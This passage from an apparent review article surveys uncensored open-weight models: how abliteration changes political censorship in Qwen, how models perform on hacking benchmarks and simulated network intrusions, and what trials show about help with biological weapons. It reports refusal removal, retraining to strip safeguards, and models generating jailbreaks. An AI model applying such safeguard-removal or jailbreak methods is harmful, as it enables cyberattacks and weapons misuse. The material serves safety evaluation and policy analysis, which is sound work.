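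Neither study tested uncensored models. Abliteration leaves most of the chat training in place, so an abliterated model would probably keep most of its slant. Fine-tuning could move the slant in either direction, depending on the opinions in the training examples.

### Censorship inherited from the original

Chinese regulations forbid public AI services to generate content that undermines national unity. Some people choose an uncensored version of a Chinese model because they expect it to be free of state censorship. Ko (2026) tested this expectation in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, comparing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, each with an abliterated copy of itself. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and so has a stake in the subject.

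The models judged 22 pairs of opposing statements in English and in Chinese, using both traditional characters (used in Taiwan) and simplified characters (used on the mainland). A score of +1 means a model always accepts the Taiwanese position, or the documented record of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and rejects Beijing's version; −1 means the opposite.

| Qwen (traditional / simplified / English) | Original | Abliterated |
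|---|---|---|
| Refusals of questions about 1989 | 7 / 7 / 9 out of 9 each | none |
| Score on 1989 | +0.09 / −0.01 / +0.06 | +0.52 / +0.42 / +0.67 |
| Score on Taiwan's status | −0.07 / −0.36 / −0.15 | +0.20 / −0.15 / +0.20 |
| Probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic | 0.92 / 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.98 / 0.80 |

Abliteration ended the refusals and made the model more accurate about the events of 1989. The original model was about as likely to accept that the army had fired on civilians as to accept a denial, while the edited copy clearly favoured the account that it had fired. But the copy still used official Chinese names for the events as if they were neutral, and still agreed that Taiwan belonged to the People's Republic. Removing the refusals removed only part of the censorship, because the model had also learned Beijing's view of Taiwan.

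The loss of refusals may not be the only cause of the change in Qwen. Of the 144 blocks of weights that differed between the original and the copy, 89 were also stored more precisely in the copy, which could have affected its answers. The models in both pairs were heavily compressed, to about 2 bits per weight.

The NVIDIA model almost never refused even before editing, and editing changed its score on Taiwan's status by no more than 0.06. However, the edited copy agreed more often with both sides' claims. With traditional characters, its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic from 0.42 to 0.60. A general tendency to agree might also contribute to the optimism in Fafuła's study and to the lower scores on TruthfulQA, where accepting a plausible myth counts as an error. None of these studies tested that explanation.

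Whether a question was written in simplified or traditional Chinese characters affected the NVIDIA model's answers much more than the edit did. The unedited model assigned a probability of 0.91 to the claim that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China when it was written in simplified characters, and 0.06 when it was written in traditional ones. The probabilities for comparable statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea were almost the same in both scripts.

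Instructions also had a larger effect than editing. When Ko gave the abliterated Qwen four sentences stating Taiwan's position, its score on Taiwan's status rose to between +0.93 and +0.97 in all three versions. The instructions contained the answers to many of the questions, so the result shows how readily the model follows them. Ko expects instructions asserting the opposite would work as well.

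## Tests of help with malware and network attacks

Abliteration usually leaves most of a model's skills intact, so an uncensored copy is probably about as good at hacking as its original. Researchers test this ability at three levels. They ask a model about an attack and judge its written answer, give it a contained exercise such as breaking one flawed program, or connect it to a simulated company network and record how far it carries an intrusion on its own. Unmodified official releases often help at all three levels, which limits how much removing refusals can add.

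### Written answers about attacks

Halloran also tested whether the six small models from his hallucination study would help with hacking. He measured refusals with StrongREJECT, a general set of 323 harmful requests. To measure help with hacking, he used Meta's CyberSecEval 3, which has 1,000 requests in ten categories based on a public catalogue of attackers' methods. GPT-4o judged whether each answer would help achieve the attack's goal.

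| Model | Refusals: original | Abliterated | Help with attacks: original | Retrained | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4% | 38.7% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 9.9% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5% | 22.4% | 93.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.1% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 26.2% | 92.7% | 88.1% | 94.7% |
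| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 26.5% | 59.0% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

Abliteration cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusals from 98.4% to 9.9% in one test. In another, its help with attacks rose only from 98.1% to 98.6%, because the original model already helped with almost everything in that test.

As with GLM-5.3, the refusal training may have covered openly harmful requests but not technical ones. A high refusal rate on a general test therefore does not show that a model will refuse to help a hacker.

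The help scores don't show much about the models' skill, because GPT-4o judged the text of the answers and nobody ran the code. The edited 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored about the same as a Llama model twice its size, which suggests the test mainly measures whether a model will write something relevant.

Editing increased help by 30 points in the ordinary Qwen3 4B and by 23 points in the Qwen2.5 14B reasoning model, both of which had helped less often to begin with. In the other four models, help rose by an average of 1.8 points. Llama's result is therefore a reason to interpret these tests carefully, but it does not mean that abliteration never increases help with hacking.

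Retraining made three of the models less helpful to an attacker, probably because it damaged them. Halloran notes that the abliterated copy scored higher than the retrained one in all six cases, but in two the margin was 0.2 points or less. Retraining the abliterated copies on ordinary instructions restored many of their refusals, but it reduced help with attacks in half of the models and increased it in the other half.

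Halloran also had the models write jailbreaks against two other models, with up to 20 tries at each of 200 harmful goals. Abliteration raised the success rate in all 12 comparisons, by about 11 points on average. This test measures whether an attack works, which is closer to a practical result than judging written advice. However, the original Llama 3.1 8B was both one of the targets and the judge of success, and a small model may score such responses unreliably.

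### Contained exercises

A computer can check the outcome of a contained exercise, so nobody has to judge whether an answer looks useful. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The model tries to build a working attack on each flaw and earns more points the more control the attack gives it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used this test on Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

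The difference was greatest for the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the target. Kimi K3 did this for none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did it for 20 on average. A model can therefore make progress on an attack without producing one that lets a criminal take control of a computer.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also examined when the model refuses to help with hacking, and found a split like the one in Halloran's results. Researchers wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench exercises of up to 300 turns each.

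Abliteration might make GLM-5.2 answer more of the blunt requests, but it could not reduce refusals on the exercises because the model refused none of them. CAISI did not test a copy with its refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound because they cover only misuse through prompts.

### Simulated intrusions

A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines and divides the intrusion into 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model begins with access to the network and has to plan each step, run commands and recover from its mistakes.

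UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the range on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 was limited to 100 million tokens, or nearly 80 million words, per attempt. It completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

The average combines one complete intrusion with nine attempts that must have ended around step 15. One success in ten attempts also gives a very uncertain estimate of Kimi K3's success rate. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%.

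Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the intrusion or the exploit exercises. Because it had few refusals to remove on these tasks, an abliterated copy would probably have done about as well as the official release. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The institutes switched off the US models' external safeguards for the comparison, so the scores measure what those models can do. Members of the public, who use them with the safeguards on, may get less help. For a criminal without special access, a weaker model that complies could be more useful than a stronger one whose safeguards block the work.

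Irregular, which later tested GLM-5.3, ran Kimi K3 on its own machines at all three of its difficulty levels. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model succeeded several times on contained tasks and was the first open-weight model confirmed to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. GLM-5.2 had often completed an early stage of these scenarios but never a whole one.

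Kimi K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest test, open-ended research on real software, but solved none of it. Irregular attributes the remaining gap with closed models more to unreliability over long tasks than to missing knowledge. This fits the results from The Last Ones, where Kimi K3 could finish but usually did not.

A later test by the evaluation company Vals found a narrower gap. In two simulated company networks, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the goals and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on a WIRED story. In the harder network, which led from one company into another, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

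These 27 goals are 87% of the total, which is higher than the OpenAI model's overall score, so the model must have scored lower in the network meant to be easier. The choice of scenario can therefore change the size of the gap. Counting goals also makes models look closer than counting completed intrusions does, because a model gets credit for the early stages of an attack that later fails.

### The lag behind closed models

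Researchers often express the gap between open and closed models in months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, found closed models with similar scores, and counted the months between the release dates.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 contained exercises. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in security, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight suited an expert with more than ten years. AISI also ran each model through The Last Ones ten times.

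| Open-weight model | Result on the 70 exercises | Lag | Result in The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

The headline figure fits GLM-5.2 but is too low for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the simulated network, where it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. That model was not among the best at hacking. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer ranges than exercises. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

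AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In its earlier internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months. The gap had therefore narrowed, but AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

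When closed models improve suddenly, an open model can match the best system of a few months ago and still be far behind the current one. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on AISI's exercises, but it scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, while Mythos Preview, which came out earlier, scored 57.2%.

CAISI (2026) reported a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This figure covers general ability in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI chose its tests without looking at the results and included some that were not public, which makes its estimate more credible.

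CAISI combined the test results using a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. CAISI found the values that best fit all the results and converted each model's ability into points.

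DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 had 999 and GPT-5.5 had 1,260. A gap of 200 points means the stronger model has about three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance.

Hacking made up only a fifth of the weighting behind the eight-month figure, so that figure is not directly comparable with AISI's estimate. On the hacking test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI inferred the 32% from a sample of the tasks. It also found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind closed models in general ability and about four months behind in hacking, which suggests that the lag depends on the subject.

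Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, where GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models. In December 2026 Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cited a lag of 4 to 6 months from AISI's reporting, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The estimates come from different models and tests, so they do not show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

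The lag also depends on whether one counts a model's best attempt or its usual performance. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, but on average it still stopped near the middle.

### Simulated and defended networks

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-defended network because it has no security staff or defensive software, its designers built a route through it, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's success only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

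The lack of defenders matters especially for a model that usually fails. Kimi K3 could fail nine times in the simulation and lose only computing time, whereas in a monitored company the first failure might lead staff to shut the attacker out. But a criminal who doesn't care which company they attack can try many networks and needs only a few to be poorly monitored.

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with protective software on its machines and no planted attack route. The NCSC helped review its security design. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. All three are closed OpenAI models, and AISI had disabled their hacking safeguards.

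Zero Energy still had no people or AI systems responding to the attack. Help Net Security reports that, unlike most real networks, the network was also small, used no cloud services and had no real users, and that AISI had turned off one of the protections built into Windows. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Haigh said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

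Simulations can therefore overstate the danger to a well-run organisation and understate the danger to a poorly run one. They also leave out the human attacker. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a person, and notes that human guidance could improve the models' results. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has recorded since September 2026 exploited weaknesses that were not new, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

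Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027. AISI could test the Astra models without their safeguards only because it had special access. Anyone with enough hardware could do the same with an open-weight model.

### Home computers and data centres

The models that Halloran tested have 4 to 14 billion parameters and can run on a home computer when compressed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, 200 times as much as a 14-billion-parameter model. It uses only 104 billion parameters at a time, which makes it faster, but the computer must still store the rest.

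CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on data-centre graphics processors. People who can't afford these processors can rent them or pay a company that hosts the model, often cheaply. AISI estimated that one full-length run in its ranges costs $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI used other hosts, so the actual costs may differ. In the Vals test, a run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

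Small and large models pose different risks. A small uncensored model is available to far more people than a large one, and its owner can use it offline, leaving no record with a provider. It can explain attacks and write code, but Halloran's scores do not show that the code works or that the model can manage an intrusion. The user probably has to do much of the work.

A large model could do much more of that work itself and repeat it against many targets. But fewer people can run one on their own hardware, and anyone who rents the computing power leaves a payment record. A company that hosts the model can also choose to monitor requests and close accounts. Although the developer no longer controls the weights, access to large models therefore still depends on businesses that could restrict misuse.

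This division may not last. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models. The estimates of 4 to 8 months apply to open-weight models that need a data centre, and don't include the further delay before a model that runs at home reaches the same level. The government institutes did not report testing a home-sized model on The Last Ones.

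### The benefit to defenders

Security staff can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Open-weight models have an advantage here because an organisation can run them without sending confidential code to an outside company. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, says low prices also help companies that want to test their own networks.

The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, giving the example that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't.

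The disagreement is partly about who can act on a discovery. A software company that finds a flaw in its own product can release a fix for every customer. A hospital still has to install that fix, perhaps on equipment it cannot easily switch off, and the model does little to speed that up. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, which is much harder for those with old systems and few staff.

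Some evidence suggests that giving defenders access first helps. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a closed model, to 13 large US companies in April 2026. The companies then disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected based on a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology firms, according to a summary that Mediafax reproduces. The gain was only about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, which may already have been better placed to find flaws, and the number of disclosures does not measure how many attacks the disclosures prevented.

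This evidence supports using capable models in defence, but not necessarily publishing their weights, because Anthropic controlled who had access. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A company that publishes the weights of a leading model removes that time for everyone, including organisations that had no early access.

The benefit to defenders is also a weak argument for removing refusals. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did technical security work without any editing, so many defenders can use the official releases. Some professional testers do meet refusals, as Cracken AI did when Kimi K2 refused every hacking request in the company's own set. Those testers can edit a private copy for that work without publishing it.

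## Chemical and biological weapons: knowledge tests and trials with people

Researchers can't test a model's help with chemical and biological weapons from start to finish, as they can with a simulated network attack, because nobody can safely build such a weapon to see whether the advice was right. Instead, they test what the model knows about related science, ask experts to rate plans that people write with its help, and measure whether it helps beginners do harmless laboratory work.

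These tests show that removing refusals greatly increases how much information about weapons a model will provide. There is much less evidence that this information helps anyone make a weapon. In the largest laboratory trial, 5.2% of novices with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of novices who had only the internet.

### From an answer to a weapon

A person trying to make a chemical or biological weapon needs knowledge, practical skill and materials, and has to avoid detection. A model's answer mainly supplies knowledge. Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A chat model can't provide materials or equipment, and each purchase or accomplice gives the police another chance to discover the plan. Failure in any of these areas can stop the project.

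*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, distinguishes six limits on an attacker: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. How much an answer helps therefore depends on who receives it. The same answer might save a trained scientist weeks of reading but be useless to a beginner who has no laboratory and can't tell whether it is correct.

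Orr's abliterated models answered nearly every request about chemical and biological weapons, but a compliance rate does not measure any of these limits.

### Model size and the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated how much more dangerous a model becomes without refusals. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, before and after removing refusals by fine-tuning or abliteration.

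The safety gap is the difference between the edited model's score for "effective dangerous capabilities" and the original's. Each score is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the model's compliance rate on harmful questions by its accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). An AI model wrote the harmful questions, which include 283 about biological weapons and 312 about chemical weapons. The WMDP is a multiple-choice test with nearly 4,000 harmless questions about biology, chemistry and computer security.

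Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with questions about biological weapons from under 5% in most of the Llama models to as much as 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions increased with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest.

If an edit raised compliance from 4% to 95% in both of those models, the small model's score would rise from 0.02 to 0.52 and the large model's from 0.03 to 0.81. The gap would be 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with model size in both families.

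The original models' scores stayed low at almost every size because they refused so often. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more often than the other Llamas. A developer who tests only the official release could therefore see little difference between a small model and a large one, even though the large one would be much more useful to an attacker once its refusals are removed.

The scores are only a rough guide to danger. Random guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right, so a model with no relevant knowledge that complied with 95% of requests would still score about 0.24. Other strategies do better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. The smallest Llama's accuracy was only about nine percentage points higher than that.

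Multiplying the two measurements also assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score may overestimate the danger if this assumption is wrong. They did not check whether the answers to the harmful questions were correct.

Like Halloran's tests, the study found that abliteration damages models less than fine-tuning does. An AI judge typically scored the fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 points below the originals', but abliteration changed the scores little. The researchers could not abliterate the 405-billion-parameter Llama on their hardware, so its result comes from fine-tuning alone.

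### OpenAI's worst-case tests

A determined attacker could remove a model's refusals and also train it to be better at dangerous tasks. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a well-funded group could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on biology tasks while using a web browser.

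A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology in OpenAI's safety policy if it can give novices meaningful additional help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this threshold. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and did worse than o3 on the other three internal tests. One of those three asked for long written answers about biological threats. The original gpt-oss refused to answer and scored 0, while the retrained model scored higher than human experts. But the retrained model was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological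 risks, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on them and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser. This suggests that someone with an ordinary uncensored copy and a search tool could get much of the same benefit without a million-dollar budget.

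The study concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available from open models but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI had an interest in this finding, which contributed to its decision to release the model. The comparison probably exaggerated the risk from gpt-oss because the researchers did not retrain the other open models. However, their limited biology training data may have led them to understate the risk, since an attacker with better data might get further.

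Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could add up to a dangerous level without any single release making a clear difference. They thought that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Newer open-weight models

Open models have improved considerably since those tests. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests, according to DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months for a later DeepSeek model. Even with that lag, a leading open model from 2026 would have greater general ability than o3, which came out in spring 2025.

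In July 2025 OpenAI treated a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry. Judging by their general ability, some open models may have reached it since, though their skill in biology could differ. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI does not settle this because it focused on hacking. GLM-5.2 did not refuse SaferAI's biology tasks, but that is not evidence of how well it can do them.

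Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, published guidelines called *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026 with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The guidelines argue that developers of open-weight models should act at an earlier sign of danger than developers of closed models, who can rely partly on safeguards outside the model.

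Tse and colleagues also expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The barrier is lower for an attacker who only wants answers, since at least one company already sells access to an edited version of GLM-5.3.

### Measuring uplift in written plans

To measure uplift, researchers must compare people who have a model with people who don't, and decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. Some early studies did not meet this standard. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom exercise that had no comparison group. It also cites a trial by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, which compared 15 small teams planning biological attacks with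 or without AI models from summer 2023. The trial found no significant difference in the quality of the plans.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, proposed stricter criteria. They define a novice by a minimum and maximum level of education. In biology, for example, participants must have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a major or minor in the field. The scenarios must involve weapons capable of causing at least 100 casualties and cover the main stages of an attack, from obtaining materials to avoiding detection. The model counts as providing "material uplift" only if its benefit over public tools is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

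The researchers applied these criteria in a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group of novices wrote plans with a search engine and revised them the next day with an AI model. A second group used only the search engine, and a third used the model from the start. The researchers could therefore measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts who did not know which group had written each plan rated its accuracy, completeness and chance of success, including the chance that security forces would stop the attacker.

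The experts sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as those of a specialist teacher, but good instructions did not always lead to a measurably better plan. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which cause harm through radiation without a nuclear explosion.

This does not prove that the model gave no help with chemical or biological weapons, because a study can miss a real effect. The experts also judged written plans, so the results do not show whether the novices could have carried them out. Gupta and colleagues say their results describe a controlled pre-release evaluation, not the behaviour of the model the public uses.

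### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with practical work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

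All participants first received four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more favourable one later.

The participants had five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. These tasks imitate parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

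| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by only one person in the core sequence, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants, but the difference in growing cells was significant among those who attended regularly.

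The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The models therefore seem to have helped people make progress, even though few finished the core sequence.

Because so few people finished, the researchers used a statistical model to combine the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is within that range.

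Suppose 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at a task using only the internet. The estimate implies that about 28 would succeed if they could also use AI models, with an interval of about 15 to 52.

This makes it unlikely that the models tripled novices' average chance of success on such tasks, but they may have doubled it or slightly reduced it. A doubling could matter a great deal when a single success might be catastrophic, so the trial is not evidence that the models were harmless.

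The result for the core sequence is even less certain. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. Because the actual completion rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' records suggest some reasons why the models did not help more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, so although the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group, it was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

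Novices may also lack the knowledge to notice a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question, so an uncensored model that confidently answers every question could mislead them.

### Which models the trial tested

The AI group used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the final weeks. The models ran without their external safety filters.

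Hong and colleagues do not report removing the models' refusals, but refusals probably had little effect because the participants were doing ordinary biology. The trial therefore tested how much capable models help novices, but it provides no direct evidence of how much more they would help without refusals.

A small uncensored model on a home computer would probably be less capable than the models in the trial, so the 1.42 estimate may be too high for it. The estimate may be too low for the largest open models of late 2026. The result could also change if people get better at using AI models as they become more familiar with them.

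A real attempt to make a weapon would be harder than the trial, because the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. However, a trained scientist might get more from a model than a novice would, which the trial did not test. The trial also did not include any work related to chemical weapons.

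### Filtering dangerous material from training data

A developer could also try to limit misuse by leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data, because a copy with its refusals removed can reveal only what the model has learned.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Before training some of the models, they removed documents about biology with possible weapons uses. The stricter version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

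The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on weapons-related biology. They did no better than chance on one version of the WMDP biology test that prevented them from comparing the possible answers.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of related text. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge.

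However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on the biology questions when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A search tool could supply such passages, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same tool without the model. Adding a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic made the models worse at using the passages, but none of the defences worked against retraining and supplied passages together.

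Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later tested the same models and dispute whether filtering itself made them resistant to retraining. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that a model that lacks information will not necessarily be slow to relearn it.

OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. But in OpenAI's tests with refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. This suggests that a modest reduction in biology data may achieve little. It does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues' results, because halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing it.

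In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with repeatedly training a model, during pretraining, to become worse at predicting medical text, a harmless substitute for dangerous material. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to reach an unfiltered model's level as one trained with filtering alone. The method is promising, but they tested it only on small models and without weapons-related material.

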